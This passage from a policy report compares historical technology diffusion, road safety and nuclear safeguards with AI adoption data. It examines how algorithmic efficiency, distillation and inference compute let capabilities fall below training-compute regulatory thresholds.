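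It is less clear why the long-run gap has widened. Comin (2016), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, argues that genes, climate and political institutions are unlikely explanations, because differences in these have stayed constant or narrowed while differences in how intensively countries use technologies have grown. He favours an explanation based on knowledge. Firms usually find a profitable use for a new machine because they have worked with an older one, so countries that adopted early gain an advantage with each new technology. This is a conjecture, though it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations need years to learn what a new method is good for. It also suggests that a country can receive a technology long before many people there know how to use it well.

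### Whether digital technologies break the pattern

The most recent test is *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. It adds six technologies to the list, bringing the total to 31. Three are green technologies (electric cars, solar power and wind power), and three are generations of mobile phone network (2G, 3G and 4G).

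The average lag barely changes, at 41 years. Fink and colleagues summarise the trend as a fall from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Their detailed estimates for recent networks are shorter, at 7 years for 3G (2001) and 2 years for 4G (2009).

New inventions do not always spread quickly, however. The average lag is 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. These figures depend heavily on the start date chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on the roads before 1900 and did not sell in large numbers until the 2010s. Anyone measuring an adoption lag for AI could likewise get very different answers depending on which system they started from.

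Average intensity is 53 per cent of the level in advanced economies, slightly above the earlier estimate. This average again includes the advanced economies, and a regression that separates the two groups gives 44 per cent for developing ones. For technologies invented before 1990, relative intensity in developing economies falls by 0.29 per cent with each later year of invention, so the earlier divergence remains but is weaker. For those invented after 1990, it rises by 1.22 per cent a year. On average, intensity is 110 per cent of the advanced level for 2G, 98 per cent for 3G and 135 per cent for 4G. Fink and colleagues see evidence that poorer countries have skipped fixed telephone lines and taken up mobile networks more intensively than rich ones.

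That is probably too strong, because the figures for all three networks count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Once a network reaches everyone, its coverage figure also stops rising, even if people use it more. A rich country where everyone streams video all day gets the same coverage score as a poorer one where everyone lives near a mast but few can afford data.

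Measures closer to actual use show no such reversal. In the same paper, average intensity is 43 per cent for mobile phones, 44 per cent for the internet and 50 per cent for personal computers. The apparent convergence is also based on only three technologies and 98 estimates, 83 of them for developing economies. In a different version of the regression, the estimated yearly gain falls from 1.22 to 0.45 per cent.

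The gap in arrival could be reopening. In the same data, lags for inventions since 1990 have shortened faster in advanced economies than in developing ones. The comparison relies on only 12 estimates for advanced economies, and Fink and colleagues advise caution about it.

The working paper therefore gives good evidence that digital technologies become available almost everywhere within a few years, but weak evidence that people then use them equally. Availability still matters because, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, slow adoption does not protect against misuse.

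### What the estimates can and cannot show

Both sets of estimates depend on a model that assumes a technology's curve bends the same way in every country and a country's lag stays constant over time. Comin and Mestieri tested the first assumption by letting the bend vary, and in 94 per cent of cases they could not reject a common shape. In other versions of the model, relative intensity declined by between 0.37 and 0.89 per cent a year, compared with 0.50 per cent in the main version, so the divergence remains but its size is uncertain.

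Discarded cases are a bigger worry. Comin and Mestieri could use 65 per cent of their country-technology pairs, and Fink and colleagues 57 per cent. For 2G, only 23 out of 110 were usable. The rest gave arrival dates that were well before the invention or too imprecise to trust. Comin and Hobijn explain that some records are too noisy to show a bend, and some begin long after the technology arrived, when the bend has nearly gone. Others curve the wrong way, as in some African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war. The averages may therefore leave out countries in turmoil, where a new technology might be expected to do unusual damage.

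The most important limit for AI is that the figures measure use and income, and neither measures harm. A tonne of shipping counts the same whether the ship is safe or about to sink. Diffusion data can show who is exposed to a technology, but the harm also depends on how dangerous each use is:

total harm = number of uses × average harm per use

For at least one very common technology, most use is in rich countries, but most of the harm falls in other countries, where each use does more harm on average.

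### Cars: weak protection can outweigh light use

In 1949 the British statistician Reuben Smeed compared road deaths in 20 countries using figures for 1938. He found that a simple formula fitted them fairly well:

D = 0.0003 × (n × p²)^(1/3)

D is the number of deaths in a year, n the number of registered vehicles and p the population. A country of 50 million people with 1 million vehicles would have about 4,100 deaths a year. With 8 million vehicles, the same country would have about 8,100. Deaths double because the cube root of eight is two, while deaths per thousand vehicles fall from 4.1 to 1.0. Smeed's own explanation was that people put up with a certain number of deaths and demand safety measures only when deaths exceed it.

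Smeed's law describes the early decades of driving much better than later ones. For Great Britain today, with about 66 million people and 41 million vehicles, it gives roughly 17,000 deaths a year, but the actual number in recent years has been between 1,600 and 1,700. The law also implies that total deaths rise whenever vehicles and population do. Yet according to Global NCAP's *WHO reports road safety progress as global leaders adopt new Declaration*, road deaths worldwide fell by 9 per cent between 2011 and 2025, and the death rate fell by 21 per cent, while the world gained more than a billion motor vehicles.

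The original finding has held up in direction, as vehicles are usually most dangerous where they are few and recently introduced. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) puts 92 per cent of the world's road deaths in low- and middle-income countries, which have around 60 per cent of its vehicles. High-income countries have the other 40 per cent of vehicles and 8 per cent of deaths, so deaths per vehicle are almost eight times as high in the poorer group.

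Road deaths per person also differ, though by less. According to the United Nations' *Improving global road safety* (2026), the risk is up to three times as high in low- and middle-income countries as in high-income ones. Cars have one of the lowest intensity scores in Comin and Mestieri's data, so road deaths are concentrated in countries where diffusion data show light car use.

A study by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, found higher rates of road injury in high-income countries, even though about 90 per cent of road deaths occurred in poorer ones (reported in Fortune, 2026). More driving probably brings more crashes, and better protection means that many people are injured in crashes that would otherwise have killed them. Differences in recording may also contribute, because the study had to estimate figures for countries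 with incomplete data.

Most of the measures that prevent road deaths are ordinary. WHO estimates that a properly worn helmet cuts a motorcyclist's risk of death more than sixfold and that a seat belt can halve the risk for someone in a car. A 1 per cent rise in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 4 per cent. Footpaths, police who enforce drink-driving laws and ambulances that arrive quickly also save lives.

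More than half of the people killed on the roads are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so many of the victims never chose to use a car. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) counts 1.16 million deaths in 2025. Protection has improved unevenly, with deaths falling by 36 per cent in WHO's European region and rising by 17 per cent in its African region.

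Knowledge about safety spread less reliably than cars did. A country that adopts a technology decades late could in principle copy rules that others have already worked out. Many countries that acquired large numbers of vehicles after 1970 could have copied seat belt laws and crash standards, but their safety measures have often not kept pace with traffic. When a technology spreads everywhere within two years, countries lose even this opportunity, because it reaches all of them before anyone has worked out the rules.

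A law that placed safety duties only on makers of the most powerful new cars might prevent some spectacular crashes, but most road deaths involve ordinary vehicles on unsafe roads. Rules for manufacturers can still work when they apply to the vehicles most people drive. For example, WHO recommends that every new vehicle pass front and side impact tests and have electronic stability control, which helps a driver stay in control in a skid.

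### Nuclear material: the danger needs a scarce input

Nuclear weapons are the clearest opposite case. Making one requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are rare, hard to produce and possible to measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, plans its work around thresholds called significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives these values:

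| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% uranium-235 or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |

The thresholds are higher for materials that need more processing before they can be used in a weapon. Low-enriched uranium must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, so its limit is three times that for highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so its 10-tonne limit contains about 71 kg of uranium-235, close to the 75 kg limit for low-enriched uranium.

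The agency also bases its target times for detecting a diversion on roughly how long someone would need to turn the material into weapon components. The targets are one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut these limits to about an eighth because a skilled designer needs far less material. Better weapon design can thus make a fixed limit too loose, just as more efficient algorithms can make a compute threshold too loose. But any nuclear explosion requires some minimum amount of fissile material, however good the design. Nobody has shown that a given AI ability requires a comparable minimum of training compute, beyond the trivial point that it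 can't be zero.

A quantity threshold works well for nuclear material because every nuclear weapon needs it and it cannot be copied. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the owner has 8 kg less, so inspectors can find the theft by weighing and counting. Two bombs need about twice as much plutonium as one. The danger of a given amount also barely changes over time, so the IAEA does not have to guess how dangerous 8 kg will be in five years.

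### Which of the two AI resembles

Training compute is like nuclear material until a model is finished. While a new ability requires one of the largest training runs, a regulator can watch the few developers able to pay for one. Toner compares this to watching enrichment plants.

The comparison between plutonium and training compute holds only until the model is trained. Each nuclear weapon needs its own plutonium, but a model can be copied without another training run, and a thief who copies the parameters leaves the original in place. Each use takes some inference compute, but ordinary amounts are cheap and widely available. Whether a threshold on a scarce input can cover the risks of widespread use therefore depends on whether every harmful act consumes that input or only the first creation of the tool does.

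AI harms fall on both sides of this line. Loan scoring, rent setting and the failed sepsis warning closely resemble the car case. The systems are ordinary, the harm per use depends on staff, appeals and testing, and the victims are often not the users. A tenant whose rent rises did not choose the software, just as a pedestrian did not choose the car. The spread of earlier technologies suggests that such tools can reach almost every country quickly, while the road figures suggest that heavy use poorly predicts where most harm will occur. A tool may do more harm at a clinic that rarely uses it but has no one to check its predictions than at a large hospital that uses it every day.

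Weapons that could kill many people are a mixed case. An AI model might supply knowledge that was once scarce, and anyone could get that knowledge from a copy of the model. But someone who wanted to use it to spread a disease would still need a pathogen, equipment and practical skill. If any of these stays scarce, controlling it would resemble nuclear safeguards more closely than a compute threshold does, because each attempt would need the scarce input again. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of the defences Toner recommends, works on this principle. Large-scale automated hacking could also stay closer to the nuclear case if it needed thousands of chips to run for weeks, but the scarce input would then be inference compute, which the present thresholds do not count.

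Cars are an imperfect guide too. A careless driver endangers the people nearby, while a fault in a popular AI model can appear in every copy at once, in many countries. This makes the case for duties on developers stronger than the car comparison suggests, because one correction could protect everyone who uses the model. Car makers have a similar duty to recall faulty cars. But the reason for such a duty would be the number of people who depend on the product, and training compute is only a rough proxy for that number.

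## How far and how heavily AI is used in different countries

Total harm depends on the number of uses as well as the harm from each one, and the number of people using generative AI is now fairly easy to estimate. Less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a fifth of the world's working-age people use generative AI, and its users live in nearly every country. People in richer countries still tend to use it more heavily. How much of this use a compute threshold covers depends on which models people use, and companies publish far less about that.

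### How researchers count AI use

The widest measure, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft starts with anonymous data sent back by its own software, then corrects for the local market share of different devices and operating systems, internet access and population. In countries where most people go online only by phone, the estimate therefore relies mostly on these corrections. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the technical paper behind the series, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the method to 147 economies and acknowledge that using data from Microsoft's users alone may bias it.

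Some countries have too little data for their own estimate and are assigned a regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), which republishes the figures. Coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure leaves out AI features inside other software, and it counts users regardless of how much they use AI, so someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

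The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts website visitors instead. Its *How people are using GenAI chatbots* divides estimates of unique visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from the web analytics firm Similarweb, by population. Across the countries in the Global Partnership on AI, the average rose from about 18 per cent in January 2025 to 28 per cent a year later. Singapore went from 36 to 63 per cent. That is close to Microsoft's 63.4 per cent for early 2026, but the two figures would differ on a common base, because Microsoft divides by people aged 15 to 64 and the OECD by the whole population.

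The OECD count excludes other chatbots because their users almost always visit one of the big three as well. That may be reasonable for counting people, but the count then doesn't show how much they use DeepSeek or other Chinese services.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, measures the amount of use rather than the number of users. It divides each country's share of all Claude.ai use by its share of the working-age population, so an index above 1 means that people there use Claude more than the country's population would predict. According to Anthropic, India had 5.8 per cent of Claude.ai use in November 2025, second only to the United States. India has roughly 18.5 per cent of the world's working-age people, so its index is about 0.31. Excluding China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, raises India's share of the working-age population to about 23 per cent and lowers its index to 0.25.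 India therefore ranks second in total use even though its use per working-age person is well below average.

OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, covers the consumer versions of ChatGPT. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending some 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. More than 70 per cent of the messages were unrelated to paid work, and user numbers were growing fastest in poorer countries.

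AI companies can measure use only among their own customers. Official surveys avoid this problem, but they are slower and cover fewer countries. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. Answers depend heavily on wording. The share of US firms reporting AI use jumped in late 2025, when the Census Bureau widened its question from use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function.

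Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell AI and benefit from publicity about its rapid growth. They also choose which questions their analyses answer. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few laboratories hold most data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often answer their own questions rather than those of outside researchers. The figures below are more useful for comparing countries within one series than as absolute numbers.

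### Arrival took about three years

Fink and colleagues estimate that the average adoption lag is 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, and 2 years for 4G. Generative AI seems to be spreading at a pace closer to 4G's. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft was publishing estimates of AI use for 147 economies, and in September 2025 Anthropic reported on use in more than 150 countries.

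This comparison with historical lags is inexact because those lags come from curves that span decades, and nobody has enough years of AI data to fit one. The AI lag also depends on the start date, and is up to eight years if counted from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Predictive systems are older, since American lenders were using statistical credit scores in the 1950s, but the usage reports do not measure those systems.

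Generative AI spread quickly because most users needed no new equipment. But Microsoft's first *AI Diffusion Report* notes that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use it. In some of the poorest countries, fewer than one in ten working-age people use generative AI.

Once a chatbot is available in a country, improvements reach its users there almost at once, because the developer updates the model on its own servers. Microsoft reports that use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which handled Korean much better than earlier models. Use in Japan has grown by a third since the first half of 2025, which Microsoft also attributes to better language skills. A dangerous ability would spread the same way, so a government that relies on having time to prepare after the first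 warning can't count on distance or poverty to give it more, at least where the service is available.

### Use follows income

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of rich industrial countries, including Japan, South Korea and Israel, and a Global South of developing ones. RYT9 (2026), a Thai newswire, gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026, which extend Microsoft's earlier series:

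| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| South as a share of North | 57% | 57% | 56% | 56% |

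Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) is subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide", and the gap in AI use between the North and the South has grown in every period when measured in percentage points. The ratio of their rates of use has hardly changed, because use grew by 26 per cent in the North over these periods and by 24 per cent in the South.

If the Global South were merely late, its AI use should be growing faster than the North's. It isn't, so the South looks like a light user. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern for twentieth-century technologies, which suggests the gap won't close just because the technology is new. But the evidence is weak, because the series spans little more than a year and counts users, not how much they use AI.

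Differences in internet access account for much of the gap in AI use between the North and the South. About 90 per cent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 per cent in the South. Dividing Microsoft's figures for early 2026 by these shares gives about 31 AI users per hundred people online in the North and 23 in the South, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 7. Misra and colleagues also see unmet demand in poorer countries, where many people with internet access use AI.

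Rates differ far more between individual countries than between the two averages. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3 per cent, followed by Singapore with 64.3, while Thailand has 13.4. The United States, home to most of the companies that train the largest models, is only 21st, with 33.0 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures. In early 2026 South Africa was slightly ahead of Japan, with 23.1 per cent, according to the South African technology news site IT-Online, against Japan's 22.5.

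Another way to express such gaps is the usage lag, which Fink and colleagues describe as how many years earlier the leading country had the same level of use. In 1994 Vietnam had as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1980, a lag of 14 years. Japan's rate of AI use in the second quarter of 2026, 24.7 per cent, equals the Global North's average for the second half of 2025, so by this measure Japan is less than a year behind its peers. The Global South has not yet reached the North's earliest recorded level, so it is more than a year behind, but the data don't go back far enough to show by how much.

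Countries differ more in how much they use AI than in how many people use it. In September 2025, Anthropic's index of Claude use per working-age person was 4.6 for Singapore and 2.9 for Canada, compared with 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use was about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India by this measure, while the share of people using any generative AI is only about four times as high in Singapore as across the Global South. In data from two months later, Anthropic found that income per person still explained most of the differences in use between countries. Data on Claude exaggerate the pattern, because Claude has fewer users than ChatGPT and is popular with programmers.

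European surveys, which don't rely on an AI company's data, give a similar picture. Eurostat found that 48 per cent of people in Denmark and 18 per cent in Romania had used generative AI in 2025, a ratio of less than three to one. For firms using any kind of AI, the figures were 42 and 5 per cent, a ratio of about eight to one. Opening a chatbot account is easy, but firms need longer to build AI into their work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

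Roughly two thirds of the people who use generative AI live in the Global South, even though the rate of use is lower there. The world figure of 18.8 per cent is about a fifth of the way from the Southern average to the Northern one, which implies that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people. With 28.8 per cent of them using generative AI, the North contributes about 6 of the 18.8 points, and the South contributes the other 13.

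### Which models people use

None of these cross-country measures records which model answered. A ChatGPT user may get one of several models, and since August 2025 OpenAI's software has often made the choice, sending each question to a faster or slower model. Free users who reach their limit get a smaller version.

Most people use the free versions. The Financial Times reported that about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users paid for it in autumn 2025. Paying customers get more access to the strongest models, but they don't necessarily use them. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that for almost a year, hardly any users turned to ChatGPT's "thinking" models on a given day.

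Old models disappear quickly from popular chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026, it said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Older models last longer elsewhere. A firm that has built a product on a particular model may be reluctant to switch, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely. The company that trained it can't withdraw it or see who is using it.

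The best evidence of mass use of an open-weight model comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released its R1 model with a free chatbot in January 2025. Misra and colleagues found that AI use rose sharply after the launch. Microsoft later estimated that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. A free service appeals most where a subscription costs a large part of a monthly wage, and DeepSeek also operates in countries that American companies do not serve.

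Software developers have also moved towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, published an analysis with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in late 2025. By then, open-weight models handled about a third of the text passing through the service, and Chinese open-weight models had averaged about 13 per cent over the year. These shares are probably higher than in the market as a whole, because OpenRouter's customers shop around for low prices. The data exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google and anyone who runs a model on their own machine.

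### How much of this use is above the thresholds

To place a model above or below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, one needs its training compute, and the leading American laboratories do not publish that. Epoch AI's counts of models above the European threshold rely largely on estimates. DeepSeek is more open, and its V3 model, the basis of R1, shows how such an estimate works. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Two of the six produce a prediction and four help to correct the parameters afterwards. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion parameters active at a time:

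6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute was a third of the EU's upper threshold and about a thirtieth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. By DeepSeek's account, the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost only about a twentieth as much as training V3, so it would not have brought the total up to either threshold. Millions of people in many countries therefore took up a model below both thresholds. The European Commission could in principle designate such a model because of its number of users, but the American state laws have no similar provision in their definition of a frontier model.

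Other kinds of use are harder to place:

| What people use | EU threshold, 10^25 | US state thresholds, 10^26 | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models in the leading chatbots | Probably above | Probably above for the newest | Training compute |
| Smaller models in free versions | Unclear | Unclear | Training compute and share of use |
| DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025 | Below | Below | Amount of use by country |
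| Small models on people's own devices | Below | Below | Number of users |
| Predictive systems | Outside the rules | Outside the rules | Number of people affected |

If, as the OECD team assumes, nearly everyone who uses a chatbot in its countries visits ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, then most users there deal with a company that has probably trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. A model above the threshold may not answer most of their questions, because the same companies also offer smaller models. The public data are not sufficient to estimate the share of use above either threshold in any country.

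Regulators are better placed to estimate how much everyday AI use a training-compute threshold covers. The EU's AI Act requires providers to record a model's training compute in documentation that the Commission can request. Combined with the number of users of each model, those records would provide an estimate, though it would still miss copies of open-weight models that people run themselves.

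### From use to exposure

Usage data show who could be harmed by relying on a chatbot, and can also show where a fault would spread most widely. If a popular model began to give dangerous advice about a medicine, its developer could estimate from its own records how many people in each country had asked about it.

User numbers are a poor guide to how much harm each use does. According to Microsoft, 48 per cent of internet users in the Global South have basic information and data skills, compared with 70 per cent in the North, and people with fewer skills may find it harder to spot a wrong answer. If the average user in the South were twice as likely to come to harm, the South would have about 80 per cent of the harm rather than two thirds. No one has measured the real ratio, and for cars the difference in harm per vehicle is almost eightfold.

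Usage figures also leave out people who are affected by AI but never use it, such as tenants whose landlords use rent-setting software. Deliberate misuse is almost as hard to see in these figures. In a country where millions of people use AI only for homework and emails, a few hundred skilled attackers could cause great damage without noticeably changing the adoption rate.

Who benefits from a threshold also depends on where users live. The EU and the three American states are all in the Global North, which has about a third of users. A ChatGPT user in Lagos may still benefit from European or Californian law, because a developer that corrects a model for one market will often run the corrected version everywhere. A user there whose model is below the threshold gets no such benefit and depends on whatever protection Nigeria provides.

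## How soon a capability can be had below the threshold

Models below a compute threshold keep gaining abilities that once took far more training compute. How fast this happens determines how long a law aimed at the largest training runs can cover most models with a given dangerous ability. Better algorithms alone would cut the training compute needed for a capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25, the EU's upper threshold, in a little over two years. Real models have sometimes achieved the same reduction in well under a year, because developers also train small models on the outputs of large ones, add reinforcement learning after the main training run, and let models use more computation on each answer.

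### How better algorithms bring a capability under a fixed line

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. It rises when researchers find designs that learn more from each example, or training methods that waste fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an example from image recognition, where the compute needed to train a model to correctly classify 93 per cent of the images in a standard test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

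Language models have improved slightly faster. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that better algorithms double the effect of a given amount of compute about every eight months, multiplying it by about 2.8 each year.

Suppose a capability first took C operations and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same capability takes C divided by g^t. The time until it takes only T operations is therefore

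t = ln(C / T) / ln g

If training efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 about 2.1 years later (ln 10 / ln 3). At a factor of 2.8, the wait is 2.2 years. Doubling times from 5 to 14 months are all plausible under the 2024 estimate, so the wait could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

The wait also depends on how far above the threshold the capability first appeared. At a factor of 2.8 a year, the formula gives:

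| Compute the capability first took | Wait until it needs only 10^26 (US states) | Wait until it needs only 10^25 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | None | 2.2 years |
| 3×10^26 FLOP | 1.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |

Abilities that first appear just above a threshold become available below it soonest. If a model trained with 1.1×10^26 FLOP had a new ability, another developer could match it with 10^26 FLOP about five weeks later. If the first model with an ability is below the threshold, there is no wait. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

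To keep covering the same capability, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3.6×10^25 after one year, 1.3×10^25 after two and 4.6×10^24 after three. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advised legislators to plan for updating the threshold's value and, if necessary, replacing the metric itself.

Thresholds are measured in operations, but what developers can afford to train also depends on the price of computation. The amount of computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, while the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 2.8. Together, these trends make a fixed capability about 3.9 times cheaper each year, or ten times cheaper every 1.7 years. At that rate, matching a model that cost $70 million to train in 2024, Heim and Koessler's estimate for 10^26 operations, would cost about $75,000 in 2029.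 Image recognition became cheaper at a similar pace. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training a model to 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

### More developers catch up while the leaders move ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance as the investment it requires falls. The performance effect lets every developer, including the leaders, get more performance from the same investment. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described both effects for methods that let models learn from less data.

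To illustrate the two effects, suppose that capability X takes 3×10^26 operations with today's methods, that efficiency triples every year, and that three developers have fixed budgets. The table converts each budget into the equivalent number of operations with today's methods.

| Fixed budget | Reaches X after | Worth after 1 year | Worth after 3.1 years | Worth after 5.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
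| 10^26 FLOP | 1 year | 3×10^26 | 3×10^27 | 3×10^28 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 years | 3×10^25 | 3×10^26 | 3×10^27 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5.2 years | 3×10^24 | 3×10^25 | 3×10^26 |

The largest developer is the only one with X for about two years. By the time the smallest developer reaches X, the largest can train a model worth 100 times as many operations as X needed. A threshold of 5×10^25 operations would always cover the largest developer but never the other two. It would give regulators early warning of X and later capabilities, but it would place no duties on the developers who reached X later.

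In practice, leading developers lengthen their lead over smaller ones by spending more on training and publishing less about their methods than they used to. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. When a method is unpublished, smaller developers may have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows it or discover it themselves before they benefit.

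Frontier developers' lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves performance on that task, and small developers have caught up. The opposite happens in contests, where even a slight advantage over an opponent can decide the result. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading and court cases as examples. Among harmful uses, a scam message only has to be convincing enough to work, while an attack on a defended computer network is a contest.

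The three-developer example assumes that everyone has to train their own model. Most people instead pay to use someone else's model or download one, and someone might steal one. When a large developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone gets the capability on the same day, whatever their budget.

### Training on a larger model's outputs

Distillation often trains a small model on a large model's reasoning as well as its answers. The small model doesn't have to learn that reasoning from raw text, so it needs much less training.

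Epoch AI has collected scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science with four options per question. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, which has about 33 billion parameters, scored 47 per cent in September 2024. DeepSeek then trained a Qwen model of the same size on the outputs of its large reasoning model, R1, and the resulting model scored 62 per cent in January 2025. At the time, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score, 75 per cent.

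Researchers at Stanford University and other institutions did nearly as well with far less compute. They fine-tuned the Qwen model on 1,000 worked answers, and the resulting model scored 60 per cent. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Even if each chip performed 10^15 operations per second throughout, the fine-tuning used only about 2.5×10^19 operations, or 1/400,000 of the EU's upper threshold.

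Distillation needs a more capable model to copy from, so it spreads abilities without creating new ones at the frontier. That fits the sequence account, in which large developers find an ability first. Because distillation depends on their models, large developers also have some control over how fast abilities spread. They can hide a model's reasoning or block customers who seem to be collecting answers in bulk, but they lose that control if they publish the model's parameters.

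### Reinforcement learning after the main run

Reinforcement learning lets a developer improve a finished model without repeating pre-training, the most expensive stage. A grader scores the model's attempts at tasks such as fixing a faulty program.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, is a clear example. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2, released in June, and attributed every gain to training done after the base model was built. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the new model scored 60 on an index of nine tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, 7 points above GLM-5.2 and level with the best open-weight model of the time.

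Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards California's threshold, but the amount can be small. As with R1, a developer might add 5% to its training compute and make its model much more capable. Starting from 5×10^24 FLOP, it could do that several times and still be far below 10^25. This would change if developers came to use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main training run, because a model's total would then double.

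### Trading training compute for inference compute

A model can also make up for modest training by using more compute on each answer, either by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and keeping the best one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass, but may need only 10^24 when it uses these methods.

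Gundlach and colleagues use a simple rule from earlier research that halving training compute and doubling inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Under that rule, Ansari's example would take about 100 times as much inference compute per answer.

Repeated attempts help most when a correct answer is easy to recognise. This can be true of software attacks, since the attacker can see whether the break-in worked. If a model finds a working solution in 5 per cent of independent attempts, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent, so at least one will almost certainly succeed. Repeated attempts don't help if the model has no chance of succeeding on any single attempt.

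If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 100 times the compute costs a dollar. A company that answers a billion questions a day could not afford to spend that on every answer, but a criminal with one valuable target easily could. Extra inference compute is therefore more likely to raise a model to a given capability for a few determined users than for the public.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated attacks against computer networks. An attempt using 100 million tokens of text cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. Someone could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run, but repeated attempts would still fail if the model could never manage one of the steps.

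### What estimates for real models show

Epoch AI's data show the combined effect of these methods. The data include estimates of training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single scale. The table pairs each larger model with a later open-weight model that scored at least as high.

| Larger model | Training compute | Score | Later open-weight model | Training compute | Score | Time between |
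|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | 133 | 21 months |
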